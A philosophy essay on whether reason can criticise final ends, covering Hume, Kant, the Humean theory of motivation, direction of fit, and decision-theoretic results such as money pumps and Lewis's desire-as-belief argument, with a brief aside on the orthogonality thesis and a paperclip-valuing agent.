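# Whether Practical Rationality Extends to the Choice of Final Ends

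## What it means to call a final end rational or irrational

Practical rationality is rationality in deciding and acting, as distinct from rationality in forming beliefs. Almost all philosophers agree that it includes taking suitable means to one's ends. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for that person to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to do nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether practical rationality includes anything more, and in particular whether reasoning can show that a person is mistaken about what to want in the first place. Way points out that if rationality in action is only a matter of taking means, it may not always be rational to be moral. The answer also matters for predictions about intelligent machines. If good reasoning leads any agent towards certain ends, a sufficiently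 capable machine might adopt them on its own. If reasoning only serves ends that an agent already has, a machine's ability is a poor guide to what it will pursue, and Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal) becomes easier to believe.

Suppose a woman wants to own as many bottle tops as possible. She does not hope to sell them, they do not remind her of anyone, and she does not find collecting them relaxing. She keeps her job because wages buy bottle tops, and she sees a dentist because toothache makes it harder to sort them. Wages and healthy teeth are instrumental ends, which she pursues because they help her achieve something else. The collection is her final end, which she pursues for its own sake. (Writers on AI call this a "final goal" or "terminal goal".) Most people would feel that something has gone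 wrong with her, but it is hard to say what.

Part of the trouble is that people run together three questions about a woman who collects bottle tops. The first is what could move her to act differently, which is a question for psychology. It includes whether learning that bottle tops are worthless could move her by itself, or only in combination with some further desire. The second is what she has reason to do, which depends on what counts for or against collecting, whether or not she notices it. The third is whether she is rational, which is an assessment of her own thinking and choosing.

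The word "reason" adds to the confusion because it has two uses. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or an end. A motivating reason is whatever moves the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may be both a normative reason for it and her motivating reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, which would be a motivating reason but not a normative one.

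### Coherence and reasons

The question about rationality divides again, into coherence requirements and substantive requirements. Under a coherence requirement, a person's attitudes must fit together, whatever their content. Under a substantive requirement, her ends must have certain content; for example, she must care about her own future pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) points out how little one needs to know to spot a failure of coherence. If someone intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam to get in, and does not intend to take it, her attitudes clash. One can see this without knowing her chances, the costs or whether she would enjoy the work, which one would need to know to judge whether the plan was sensible.

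The description of the bottle-top collector shows no incoherence. If she also had another final end that she believed she could not combine with collecting, coherence would require her to drop one of the two, but it could be either. So if her end of collecting bottle tops is irrational on its own, she must be breaking a substantive requirement. The dispute is over whether any such requirements apply to final ends.

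*Instrumental Rationality* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a case that shows how far what coherence requires can differ from what a person has reason to do. A madman wants above all else to set off a nuclear war, and intends to do it. He knows that intending to press a certain button is necessary and sufficient for starting the war. If he forms that intention, his attitudes are perfectly coherent. A theory that derives reasons from desires implies that he ought to form it, while a theory that derives them from what is independently valuable presumably implies that he ought not. If he still intends to start a war but refuses to press the button, he is incoherent, yet it would be very odd to urge him to correct this by pressing it.

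In *Impartial Reason* (1983), Stephen Darwall attacked a tempting argument for the view that ends create reasons. The argument starts from the premise that it is irrational not to intend what you believe to be the means to your end. If you fail to intend the means, it continues, you are failing to respond to a reason, so your reasons must depend on your ends. The entry on structural rationality adapts Darwall's example. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver. If the argument worked, Jo would have a strong reason to use the cleaver just because she had adopted that end. Darwall replies that if Jo doesn't intend to use the cleaver, her irrationality consists only in a clash among her attitudes, from which nothing follows about what she has reason to do.

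Philosophers who accept this reply have to be careful about how they word the requirement. Compare two versions, where E is an end and M a means:

- Narrow scope: if you intend E, and believe that you will achieve E only if you intend M, then you are required to intend M.
- Wide scope: you are required to do at least one of these things: intend M, give up E, or give up the belief that links them.

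If a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that doing so requires intending to kill his rival, the narrow version requires him to intend the killing. The wide version also lets him comply by giving up his intention to stay in power. The wide version has its own problems, but it shows that one can take coherence seriously without endorsing anyone's ends.

Philosophers also disagree about the word "rational", which John Broome and some others reserve for coherence. In one argument for this usage, a woman called Lois doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, yet nobody would call her irrational for eating it. Opponents answer that rationality requires people to respond only to the reasons their evidence makes available. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip defend a view on which coherence and reasonableness are two distinct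 kinds of rationality. Someone who uses the word as Broome does can hold that the collector has no reason to collect bottle tops and still not call her irrational. That person may disagree with the collector's critics only about the label. However they use the word, philosophers can still disagree about whether anything apart from what a person wants counts for or against her final ends, and whether good reasoning would bring her to see it.

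### Hume

The best-known argument against giving reason a role in the choice of ends comes from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume set out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion (his word for desires and emotions generally). He argued that we use reason either to trace abstract relations, as in arithmetic, or to discover causes and effects. Arithmetic alone doesn't move a merchant to add up his accounts; he does so only because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Discovering causes and effects doesn't move us either, unless we already care about the cause or the effect. And since only an impulse can resist an impulse, and reason supplies none, reason cannot oppose a passion. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

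Hume also gave an argument that does not depend on what moves people. A belief is a copy of something and can fail to match it, whereas a passion copies nothing. He wrote that his anger no more refers to some other object than his thirst or his height does. A passion therefore cannot conflict with truth, which Hume thought was the only way to be contrary to reason. On this view, it is not contrary to reason "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to ...". Later philosophers recast Hume's contrast between beliefs and passions as a difference in "direction of fit", according to which beliefs should change to match the world, while desires dispose us to change the world to match them.

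Hume allowed that people may call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person misjudges causes and effects and so chooses means that will not achieve the end. He illustrates both in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*. I see a fruit at a distance and wrongly imagine that it is delicious, and then I choose the wrong way of reaching it. Hume could find no other error that might enter into our reasoning about action. Even in these cases, strictly speaking, the judgment is at fault and not the passion. If the bottle-top collector longs for a rare specimen that nobody ever made, she has a false belief to correct. Otherwise, Hume has no objection to her on grounds of reason.

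Hume goes further than the view now called "Humean", which is roughly that ends are exempt from rational criticism but means are open to it. In the same passage he denied that it is contrary to reason to prefer what I acknowledge to be my lesser good. On his account, it is also not contrary to reason to know the means to one's end and not take them. The entry on instrumental rationality retells Broome's example of a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, so by Hume's account he has done nothing contrary to reason.

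Several readers, among them Jean Hampton and Elijah Millgram, conclude that Hume accepted no norm of practical reason, not even the norm of taking the means to one's ends. Kieran Setiya has objected to that reading, but Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, accepts it and thinks Hume was right. He argues that a genuine command of reason must be one that people could break and that anyone exercising reason would recognise as fair to expect of them, and that no formulation of the means-end norm meets both conditions. Few philosophers hold this position, and the example of the man on the windowsill shows why. Still, it makes Hume an uncertain source of support for the view that rationality governs only means.

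### Kant

Immanuel Kant agreed that much of practical thinking is about means. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), now better known as the *Groundwork*, he said that a hypothetical imperative presents an action as necessary for something else that one wills. A physician's rules for curing a patient and a poisoner's rules for killing one are equally good in this respect, since each set serves its purpose perfectly. Kant considered even advice about happiness hypothetical, although he thought that all human beings by nature necessarily have happiness as an end. He added that none of them can say consistently what it consists in. A categorical imperative, by contrast, commands an action without reference to any further end. Kant held that there is only one: act only on a principle that you could at the same time will as a universal law. A collector who tires of bottle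 tops no longer has to follow the rules for finding them, but she is still forbidden to get one by making a promise she intends to break. Kant conceded that no example could establish that such a command exists, because a hidden fear of disgrace might explain any apparently dutiful act. He therefore looked for an argument that did not rest on experience.

### The main positions

| Position | Central claim | What it implies about the collector |
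|---|---|---|
| Instrumentalism | Practical rationality consists only in serving the final ends an agent already has | She is irrational only if she goes about collecting badly |
| Desire-based theory | All normative reasons depend on what the agent wants | She has reason to collect, because she wants the bottle tops |
| Kantian constitutivism | Some requirements bind every agent, because meeting them is part of what it is to be an agent | She may collect, within limits that hold for her whatever she wants |
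| Realism about reasons | Some normative reasons hold whatever the agent wants | If bottle tops have no value, she has little or no reason to collect them for their own sake |
| Aristotelian views | Practical reason aims at the good, and deliberation can work out which ends to have | She can ask what place collecting has in a good life, and may find that it has none |

The first two rows are similar and often held together, but instrumentalism is about rationality and desire-based theory is about reasons. On the sceptical reading, Hume held neither. The Aristotelian row may seem to conflict with Aristotle's own claim that deliberation is about means. One way to reconcile the two is to count the parts of an end as means to it, as playing a particular bar is a means to playing a sonata. Someone who wants to live well and asks what living well would consist of is looking for means of this sort,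 and she may finish with a final end that she did not have when she began.

### Three readings of one slogan

The slogan "All practical rationality is instrumental" can mean at least three things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of instrumental rationality shows.

The claim may be that practical attitudes are incoherent only when someone intends an end but not the means. This looks false, because a person also seems incoherent if she believes she ought to apologise but refuses to intend it, or if she intends two things she believes she cannot do together. But these cases do not help the collector's critics much, since they too are failures of fit between attitudes, and the collector is guilty of none of them.

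The slogan may instead be about reasons. If it means that reasons do nothing but pass from ends to means, then there are no reasons at all, because nothing gives the ends any reasons to pass on. Christine Korsgaard, among others, argues that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone. A more modest version holds that every reason for an action is that it would help to bring about some desired or valuable state of affairs. Desire-based theorists accept this, and so can many of their opponents. For example, a hedonist who thinks that only pleasure is worth bringing about can accept it and still tell the collector that she is bringing about the wrong thing.

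The reading that would protect the bottle-top collector from criticism holds that all deliberation is about means, so there is no serious evaluative thinking to do about ultimate ends. Desire-based theorists seem committed to this, at least to some extent. On their view, a person who reflects on her ultimate ends is finding out what she in fact wants. They can still criticise some of what people set out to do. For example, a man who wants health more than anything but intends, out of habit, to have a smoke is acting against his own strongest desire. They cannot criticise the collector in this way, because her strongest desire is for bottle tops.

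## The argument from motivation: belief, desire and direction of fit

The Humean theory of motivation, which develops Hume's claim that reason alone never moves anyone to act, holds that a belief can move a person only together with a desire. If someone convinces the bottle-top collector that her collection is worthless, the new belief will change what she does only if she also wants something that collecting gets in the way of, such as a life well spent. Some philosophers conclude that reason does not govern final ends. They argue that reasoning produces beliefs, and that if beliefs alone cannot move her, reasoning alone cannot give her a new end or take away an old one.

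The theory is a claim about psychology, and one could accept it without being an instrumentalist. It also differs from the desire-based theory of reasons, because someone might need a desire in order to act on a reason she would have even without that desire. *Moral Motivation*, an essay attacking Hume's position, confusingly calls the desire-based theory "the Humean Theory of Reasons".

### Smith's argument

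Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gave the theory its best-known defence. In his view, a person has a motivating reason to do something only if she desires some outcome and believes that doing it would bring that outcome about. Few philosophers object to the part about belief. For the part about desire, Smith argued as follows:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
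2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.

It follows that anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire. The link between motivating reasons and goals comes from how we explain actions. We understand why a man is filling a kettle once we learn that he is making tea. A hiccup has a cause but no goal, so nobody has a motivating reason for hiccuping. The rest of the argument depends on what it means to say that the world "must fit" a state of mind.

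Philosophers usually explain direction of fit with a story from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record might contain the same words. But if the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and he cannot fix it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should correct it. Beliefs are supposed to differ from desires as the detective's record differs from the shopping list.

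Smith wanted to replace the metaphor with an account of how beliefs and desires behave. Hume had treated desires as feelings, but Smith pointed out that people can have desires without feeling anything, or even knowing that they have them. He imagined a man who goes out of his way every day to buy his newspaper at a stand with mirrors behind the counter. The man would deny that he goes there to look at himself, but if he would stop going once the mirrors were removed, we have good grounds for saying that he wants to look at himself. Smith therefore took a desire to be a disposition. Roughly, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person perceives that not-*p*, while a desire that *p* tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about that *p*.

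Suppose a woman believes that there is milk in the fridge and also wants there to be. Her belief and her desire have the same content. When she opens the door and sees that there is none, she immediately loses the belief, but the desire remains and motivates her to go to the shop. Smith's account describes this ordinary case correctly and explains why her belief alone could not have motivated her to go.

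Smith used "desire" to cover far more than cravings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes a common way of sorting attitudes such as hoping, fearing and suspecting into belief-like and desire-like groups, and Smith's conclusion is about the whole desire-like group. A woman may say that she intends to go to the dentist although she doesn't want to. Yehezkel (2017), in *A Defence of a Rationalist Conception of Practical Reason*, takes her to mean only that she doesn't want to go for its own sake; all things considered, she does want to go, because she wants the pain to stop. This broad sense makes the Humean theory easier to believe. It also makes the theory less informative, because even a Kantian who acts from duty alone, without any inclination, counts as having a desire.

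### Trouble with the idea of fit

Smith's account of belief relies on the word "perception". If perceiving that there is no milk includes believing it, the account is circular. If it means only that there appears to be no milk, the account gives wrong results. A straight stick looks bent in water, but people who know about refraction still believe it is straight.

David Sobel and David Copp raised this difficulty in 2001 and added counterexamples. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win, but loses the desire once she sees it losing. Her desire behaves as Smith says a belief does. Beliefs can also be stubborn. A father may go on believing that his son is honest even with the stolen goods on the table in front of him, and be disposed to make the belief true. One could reply that Smith was describing tendencies, which have exceptions. But then we need to know why the fan and the father count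 as exceptions, and the natural answer is that the father's belief is not behaving as a belief *should*. That answer relies on a standard for beliefs rather than a description of how they behave.

Lloyd Humberstone had already proposed an account in 1992 based on a person's background intentions instead of her tendencies. On his account, someone who believes that *p* intends not to believe it if it is false, and someone who desires that *p* intends that *p* should be so, given that she desires it. This helps with the father, who may well intend to avoid false beliefs about his son but fail. But an intention is itself a state that the world must fit, so Humberstone relied on one of the things he was supposed to explain. A toddler who wants milk also probably has no intentions about her own desires. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that Humberstone's analysis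 faces a problem similar to the standard one for Smith's, and that we should understand direction of fit in normative terms.

A normative account works well for beliefs, since there is something wrong with a false belief. It is much less clear what is wrong with an unsatisfied desire. If the woman never gets her milk, she has made no mistake, and it would be odd to blame the world. Kim Frost argued in 2014, for reasons of this kind, that no theory of direction of fit is correct. Such theories hold that belief and desire have the same relation to the world, and differ only in whether the mental state or the world is at fault when the two fail to match. Frost denied that there is any such shared relation, and that Anscombe had proposed one. Her shopper's list expresses an intention (or an order, if his wife wrote it), and she was contrasting mistakes in action with mistakes in judgment. A man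 who would like some butter but decides not to buy any has made neither kind of mistake.

These objections weaken Smith's case for saying that a belief can't move someone, though none of them shows that it can. His argument needs "fit" to mean the same thing in both premises that mention it. If the world must fit a state only in the sense that the person tends to make it fit, then having a goal plausibly involves such a state, but nobody has yet shown that a belief about what is worth doing can't involve the same tendency. If "fit" instead refers to a standard of correctness, beliefs and desires may well have different standards, but it is no longer obvious that whatever gives a person a goal must be a desire.

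### Beliefs that might move people

In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit replied that Smith had neither brought out the central issue nor settled it in the Humeans' favour. A critic might say this because Smith's opponents already accept much of his conclusion.

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel agreed that a desire lies behind every intentional action. But he distinguished desires that simply come over us, such as hunger, from those we have "arrived at by decision and after deliberation", which he called motivated desires. If a hungry man finds the fridge empty and decides to go shopping, he acquires a desire to buy groceries, which his hunger explains. Nagel thought that other motivated desires could be explained without an earlier desire. If I notice that I am standing on someone's gouty toe, recognising his pain as a reason to move my foot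 could explain why I want to move it. We can then say that I had a desire to move my foot, but only because I was motivated to move it.

Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, replied that Nagel had misdescribed his own view. A motivated desire must have a motive, and a motive has to embody a goal, which a belief cannot do. Smith drew a comparison with inference. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, comes to believe that the match is off. The earlier beliefs explain the later one, but they are not her *motives* for holding it. (When we call a belief motivated, we mean that it is wishful thinking.) Likewise, if beliefs ever lead a person rationally to a new desire, they explain the desire without motivating it. Nagel could accept this correction and lose very little, because it still allows that recognising a reason can give someone a desire she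 would not otherwise have had, which is what he wanted to show.

T. M. Scanlon went further than Nagel. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he rejected the common view that desire is crucial to motivating action (Copp and Sobel 2002). He used "desire" more narrowly than Smith, to mean a state in which a person's attention keeps turning to considerations that seem to her to count in favour of something. People often act without such a desire, as when they fill in a tax return. A Humean who uses the word as Smith does can agree and still say that they wanted to get the return done, so the dispute is partly about words.

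John McDowell argued that a virtuous person's way of seeing a situation can be enough by itself to move her. She sees that her friend is unhappy and would be glad of company, and this settles what she will do. Someone who stays away may accept the same statements about the friend, but McDowell would say that he does not see the situation in quite the same way. On McDowell's view, citing a separate desire to comfort unhappy friends would add nothing to the explanation of what the virtuous person does.

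Some philosophers call a state like hers a "besire", meaning a single state that is both a belief and a desire. Smith's account does not rule out such states, because the belief and the desire can have different contents. If both had the content *p*, the state would have to both disappear and survive when the person perceived that not-*p*, which is impossible. But a besire could be a belief that she ought to visit her friend and a desire to visit. It would then tend to disappear if she found out that she had no obligation to go, and to survive if she noticed that she was still at home. Ruth Millikan has argued that simpler creatures have similar states. She suggests that when a bee follows another bee's dance, it acquires one inner state that both represents where the nectar is and guides its flight there. The bee example does not show that people have moral states with two directions of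 fit, but it does suggest that the idea is coherent.

Gregory has since defended a simpler view, in *Desire as Belief* (2021). He holds that to want to do something just is to believe that you have a reason to do it. If so, the Humean theory of motivation is true, since nobody acts without a desire, but some beliefs move people because those beliefs are desires. The collector wants bottle tops because she believes that she has reason to get them, and she could be wrong about that. On this view, ends are open to criticism in the same way as any other belief. The obvious difficulty is that babies and dogs want things and do not seem to have beliefs about reasons. We also seem to want things that we believe we have no reason to pursue, as when someone who has just eaten finds herself craving crisps. Gregory's defender has to say that the dog has some simple version of the belief, or that part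 of the craver still takes the taste to be a reason. (David Lewis's theorem about desire and belief in decision theory raises a separate, formal problem.)

A more general Humean objection to all of these views is that people can lose the motivation to do something while still judging it worth doing. A man who has volunteered at a food bank for years might become depressed. He still thinks, and would sincerely say, that the work is worth doing, and he can describe what the clients need as well as ever, but he no longer feels any desire to go. If he has kept the belief and lost the desire, they cannot have been a single state. Smith used cases like this against McDowell and against besires. McDowell can answer that the man does not see the clients' need as he once did, and Gregory's defender can answer that he no longer fully believes he has reason to go. Both answers are possible, but they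 would be more convincing if there were some sign, other than his lack of motivation, that his perception or belief had changed.

The case works well against the claim that a judgement about what is best always moves the person who makes it. Milevski (2016) discusses a version of that claim on which she will, as a matter of conceptual necessity, be motivated to do whatever she sincerely judges to be her best option. It works less well against the claim that such judgements *sometimes* move people without help from a further desire. Aspirin relieves headaches even though it doesn't relieve every headache. Depression might remove a desire that the man needed all along, or it might stop his belief from having its usual effect, and an imagined case cannot tell us which. (Actual patients are a better source of evidence, and they have a section of their own.)

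Neil Sinhababu's defence of the Humean theory, the fullest in recent years, relies more on the theory's explanatory power than on direction of fit. He divides the theory into two principles. The first is that action requires a desire and a means-end belief, and no other mental state. The second is that reasoning can change what a person desires only if a desire is among its premises. He holds that besides moving us to act, desires direct our attention, make us pleased or upset at the thought of getting or missing what we want, and grow stronger when we picture their objects vividly.

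Sinhababu uses these features to deal with an example of Stephen Darwall's. Roberta, a student who has had a sheltered life, sees a film about the hardships of textile workers and decides to join a boycott, apparently without any earlier desire that would explain it. Sinhababu replies that she already wanted people not to suffer, and that the vivid images made this desire stronger. Her dismay while watching is evidence that the desire was there. A Humean could too easily invent a hidden desire whenever someone seems to be moved by a belief, and the other features offer some protection against this. If Roberta had always been indifferent to the suffering she knew about, Sinhababu's explanation would be hard to defend. His approach cannot show that every case must work like hers, since most new desires may grow out of old ones while a few do not.

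### What the theory would prove about ends

Christine Korsgaard (1996), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, first published in 1986, questioned whether any of this matters for the authority of reason. She distinguished content scepticism, which is doubt about whether rational principles can give any substantive guidance about what to choose, from motivational scepticism, which is doubt about whether reason can move us. An example of content scepticism is the common suspicion that Kant's test of universal law fails to rule anything out. Hume seems to argue from motivation to content, inferring that since reason cannot move anyone, it cannot determine what they should pursue. Korsgaard argued that motivational scepticism has no force of its own and always rests on content scepticism.

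Korsgaard accepted that a reason must be capable of moving people, but only insofar as they are rational. A person may recognise a good reason and not respond to it because she is enraged, grieving, distracted or ill. This happens even with means and ends. Someone who wants to get well, and knows that the medicine will cure her, may leave it in the cupboard, but we still regard the medicine as a means to her end. So if someone is unmoved by a supposed requirement of reason, the requirement may still exist and she may not be fully rational. To rule that out, the sceptic has to argue that reason contains no such requirement, which is content scepticism.

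Paul Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, thinks Korsgaard begs the question when she says that a rational person must be moved by reasons, since otherwise she would not be rational. He compares her to someone who claims that there are cold flames, which contain no heat but still set things alight, and who explains this by saying that a flame must ignite flammable things, since otherwise they would not be flammable. This doesn't explain how a flame without heat could ignite anything. Humeans can at least name desire as a source of motivation. Russell adds that believing a conclusion involves no movement, so it does not help to point out that good arguments convince rational people without any special mechanism. He claims only that motivational scepticism is a real and separate problem, not that Kantians could never solve it.

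Russell is right that Korsgaard gives no account of the mechanism, but the Humean account explains less than he suggests. The woman who leaves her medicine in the cupboard has a desire and a suitable belief, and still does nothing. For the desire to produce action, she must also be disposed to combine it with the belief, and that disposition is not another desire. If it were, she would need a further disposition to act on it. Korsgaard makes a related point in a more recent paper, *How We Can Be Free* (2024). Kant wondered how the categorical imperative could move us but saw no puzzle about hypothetical imperatives, because he thought they drew on ordinary desires. She argues that this was a mistake, and that conforming to both kinds of imperative is part of what it is to act at all. If so, Humeans and Kantians both have to appeal to a person's rationality at some point, though they disagree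 about how much it can do.

Smith himself holds that the Humean theory leaves the question of rational ends open. In *Reason and Desire* he argues against Korsgaard that reason cannot be a motive, and then argues that this makes no difference to whether there are requirements of reason on what we want. In the case of the gouty toe, everyone can agree that I have a desire when I move my foot. They can still disagree about where it comes from:

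- A *belief-rationalist* thinks that the belief that I am hurting the man, and could stop by moving, leads a rational person directly to want to move, much as some beliefs lead to others.
- A *desire-rationalist* thinks that the belief only tells me how to get something I already want, which is for other people to have what they want. But every fully rational being has that background desire, and anyone who lacks it is to that extent irrational.
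- An *anti-rationalist* agrees that I need a background desire, but thinks that I merely happen to have it. Someone who doesn't care about the man's toe may be unkind, but her reasoning need not be at fault.

The desire-rationalist accepts the whole Humean theory of motivation but still believes that some final ends are rationally required. Smith saw little reason to prefer one kind of rationalist over the other. Both can explain why a person might fail to move her foot, whether from ignorance or from something like rage or depression, and he thought everyday talk about desires was too unsystematic to favour either. Yehezkel also thinks the Humean theory is, on the face of it, compatible with the view that reason alone determines which final ends to pursue, although he notes that Mark van Roojen has criticised attempts to combine them.

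The Humean theory therefore counts against rational ends only with further premises, and Sinhababu's principle about reasoning is one of them. If people can reason their way to a new desire only from an old one, then belief-rationalism is false, and no argument could persuade the collector to care about something unless it started from a desire she already had. But this principle does not follow from Smith's argument, which shows at most that she must have a desire when she acts. The principle also does not refute the desire-rationalist, who can say that the collector ought to care about other people even if she could not reason her way to that concern from her desire for bottle tops.

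Ruling that out as well requires a further premise, that nothing counts as a reason for a person unless she could reach it by sound deliberation from what already moves her. Bernard Williams defended this premise, but it is a claim about reasons, and a theory of what moves people does not establish it. *What's Special about Humeanism* explains why the two claims are easy to confuse. Humean theories of reasons are appealing largely because reasons should be the sort of thing that typically moves people, and grounding reasons in desires ensures this. But many anti-Humeans also want reasons to be tied to motivation, and a desire-rationalist can connect them by saying what a rational person would want.

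## Formal results: what decision theory says about ends

Decision theory is a mathematical account of what a rational person's beliefs, preferences and choices must be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some may view it as containing, or being, a theory of instrumental rationality. Humeans can take encouragement from it, because it seems to give a complete description of rational choice without any standard for what is worth wanting. David Lewis also used it to attack the idea that desires are beliefs about what is good, an idea close to Gregory's view that desires are beliefs about reasons.

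### What the axioms require

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries, by which they meant gambles with known probabilities. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
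- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then she is indifferent between B and some gamble that yields either A or C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that yields A with some probability, and C otherwise, to one that yields B with the same probability, and C otherwise.

If someone's preferences satisfy all four conditions, we can assign a number to each outcome, called its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, weighted by probability. These numbers only summarise her preferences. An outcome has a high utility because she ranks it highly, whether or not she should.

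Writers on AI often imagine an agent that values only paperclips. Suppose it prefers whichever lottery yields more paperclips on average. It can compare any two lotteries, because either one average is larger or the two are equal, and its preferences are transitive because "more than" is transitive. If A yields ten paperclips, B four and C none, the agent is indifferent between B and a 40 per cent chance of A with C otherwise. A similar calculation works for any other three lotteries, so continuity holds. Independence holds too, because mixing A and B with the same third lottery in the same proportions shrinks the difference between their averages but cannot reverse it. The agent therefore satisfies every axiom, and so do an agent that wants as few paperclips as possible and the bottle-top collector, if she is equally single-minded.

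### Maurice's holiday

The usual argument for transitivity is that a dealer could exploit anyone who violated it. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) describes a man called Maurice who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Suppose he has £100 and a ticket for a mountaineering trip, and would pay £10 to exchange any of these options for one he prefers. A dealer sells him a ticket to Rome for the mountaineering ticket and £10. Maurice then pays £10 to stay at home, and another £10 to go mountaineering after all. He now has the ticket he started with but only £70. After two more rounds he has £10.

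Philosophers call this a money pump. It counts against a pattern of preferences and never against a single end. Maurice could escape by giving up any one of his three preferences, and the argument does not favour giving up one rather than another. The dealer cannot do the same to the paperclip agent. It accepts a trade only if it then expects more paperclips than before, so no series of trades can bring it back to where it started with less. (Maurice might also see the third offer coming and refuse the first, so the pump illustrates what is odd about his preferences better than it proves them irrational.)

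But Maurice can explain his preferences. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather visit Rome. Sightseeing bores him, so he would rather stay at home than go to Rome. But if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he would think himself a coward. He therefore sees a difference between staying at home having turned down Rome and staying at home having turned down the mountains. If we count these as separate outcomes, his preferences form a ranking with no cycle. He ranks staying at home having turned down Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and staying at home having turned down the mountains last.

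This seems a fair defence of Maurice, but Broome argues that anyone can use it. Another man might have the same three preferences and no thoughts about cowardice, and insist that staying at home is a different outcome when the alternative is different. If we let people divide outcomes as finely as they like, the same outcome never turns up in two different choices, so choices between pairs of options can't form a cycle and transitivity rules nothing out. For transitivity to rule anything out, we have to say that it is irrational to prefer one outcome to another because of certain differences between them. This is a substantive requirement on preferences, and instrumentalists reject such requirements.

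Broome argues against the "moderate" Humean, who thinks that no preference is irrational by itself but that preferences must be consistent with one another. If Broome is right, moderates must either accept some rational limits on what people care about or adopt the extreme view, which many readers find in Hume, that no preferences are irrational at all.

I think the best Humean reply is that a person's own desires can settle which differences count. Maurice dreads being a coward. He would feel ashamed at home if he had turned down the mountains, and relieved if the club had cancelled the trip before he had to decide. He probably avoids looking cowardly on other occasions too. These facts about his psychology let us distinguish the two outcomes without judging whether cowardice is worth worrying about. If the other man shows none of these signs, he has no such desire and his preferences do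 form a cycle. Sinhababu relied on similar signs in Roberta's case.

Broome points out a weakness in the Humean reply, which is that nobody ever has to choose between staying at home having turned down Rome and staying at home having turned down the mountains. If our only reason for saying that Maurice prefers one to the other is that it would make his other preferences coherent, we could say the same about anybody. The reply therefore requires other evidence of what people want, and in ordinary cases there is plenty. But such evidence doesn't help with someone who sincerely cares about a difference that seems not to matter, such as whether the name of the place he turned down begins with an R. A Humean has to say that there is nothing irrational about his preferences, as she must about Derek Parfit's imaginary man who does not mind pain on future Tuesdays.

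### Lewis's theorem

*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) begins with a case that an opponent of Hume might use. A philosophy department must choose between Neiss, an affable old friend of yours, and Meane, who is disagreeable but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that it would be good, all things considered, if he got the job. A belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that people can be moved by cold desires, like wanting to hire the best candidate, as well as by warm ones, like wanting Neiss as a colleague.

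His opponent might agree, and add that your cold desire either follows from your belief that hiring Meane would be good or is that belief. Lewis tried to show that a precise version of this claim is inconsistent with decision theory.

Let P(A) be how probable you think it is that A is true, from 0 to 1, and let A° (pronounced "A halo") be the claim that A is good. V(A) is how much you want A to be true. Lewis took his account of V from Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which V(A) is an average of the values of all the ways in which A might come true, each weighted by its probability given A. For simplicity he supposed that things are either good or not, with no degrees in between. The thesis is then:

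V(A) = P(A°)

If you are 70 per cent confident that hiring Meane would be good, you want it to degree 0.7. The argument against this claim has three steps.

1. Learning that A is true does not change V(A). The weights in the average are already probabilities given A, so they stay the same. Philosophers call this step Invariance.
2. If the thesis holds both before and after you learn A, then P(A°) cannot change either. So P(A° given A) must equal P(A°), which means that A and A° are probabilistically independent.
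3. The thesis is about any rational person at any time, so A and A° have to remain independent whatever else you learn. But they don't.

Suppose that A is "Meane gets the job" and A° is "it would be good if Meane got the job". You think each is 50 per cent likely and that they are independent, so the four combinations of true and false are equally probable. A colleague who knows the result, and whose judgment you trust completely, then tells you only that Meane has the job, or it would be good if he did, or both.

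| Possibility | Before | After you learn "A or A°" |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, but it would be good if he did | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, and it would not be good if he did | 1/4 | 0 |

The colleague has ruled out the last possibility, and the other three keep their relative probabilities. P(A°) is now 2/3. But Meane's getting the job is good in only one of the two possibilities in which he gets it, so P(A° given A) is still 1/2. According to the thesis, your desire that he get the job now has degree 2/3. If you then learn that he has got it, the thesis implies that your desire falls to 1/2, while Invariance implies that it stays at 2/3.

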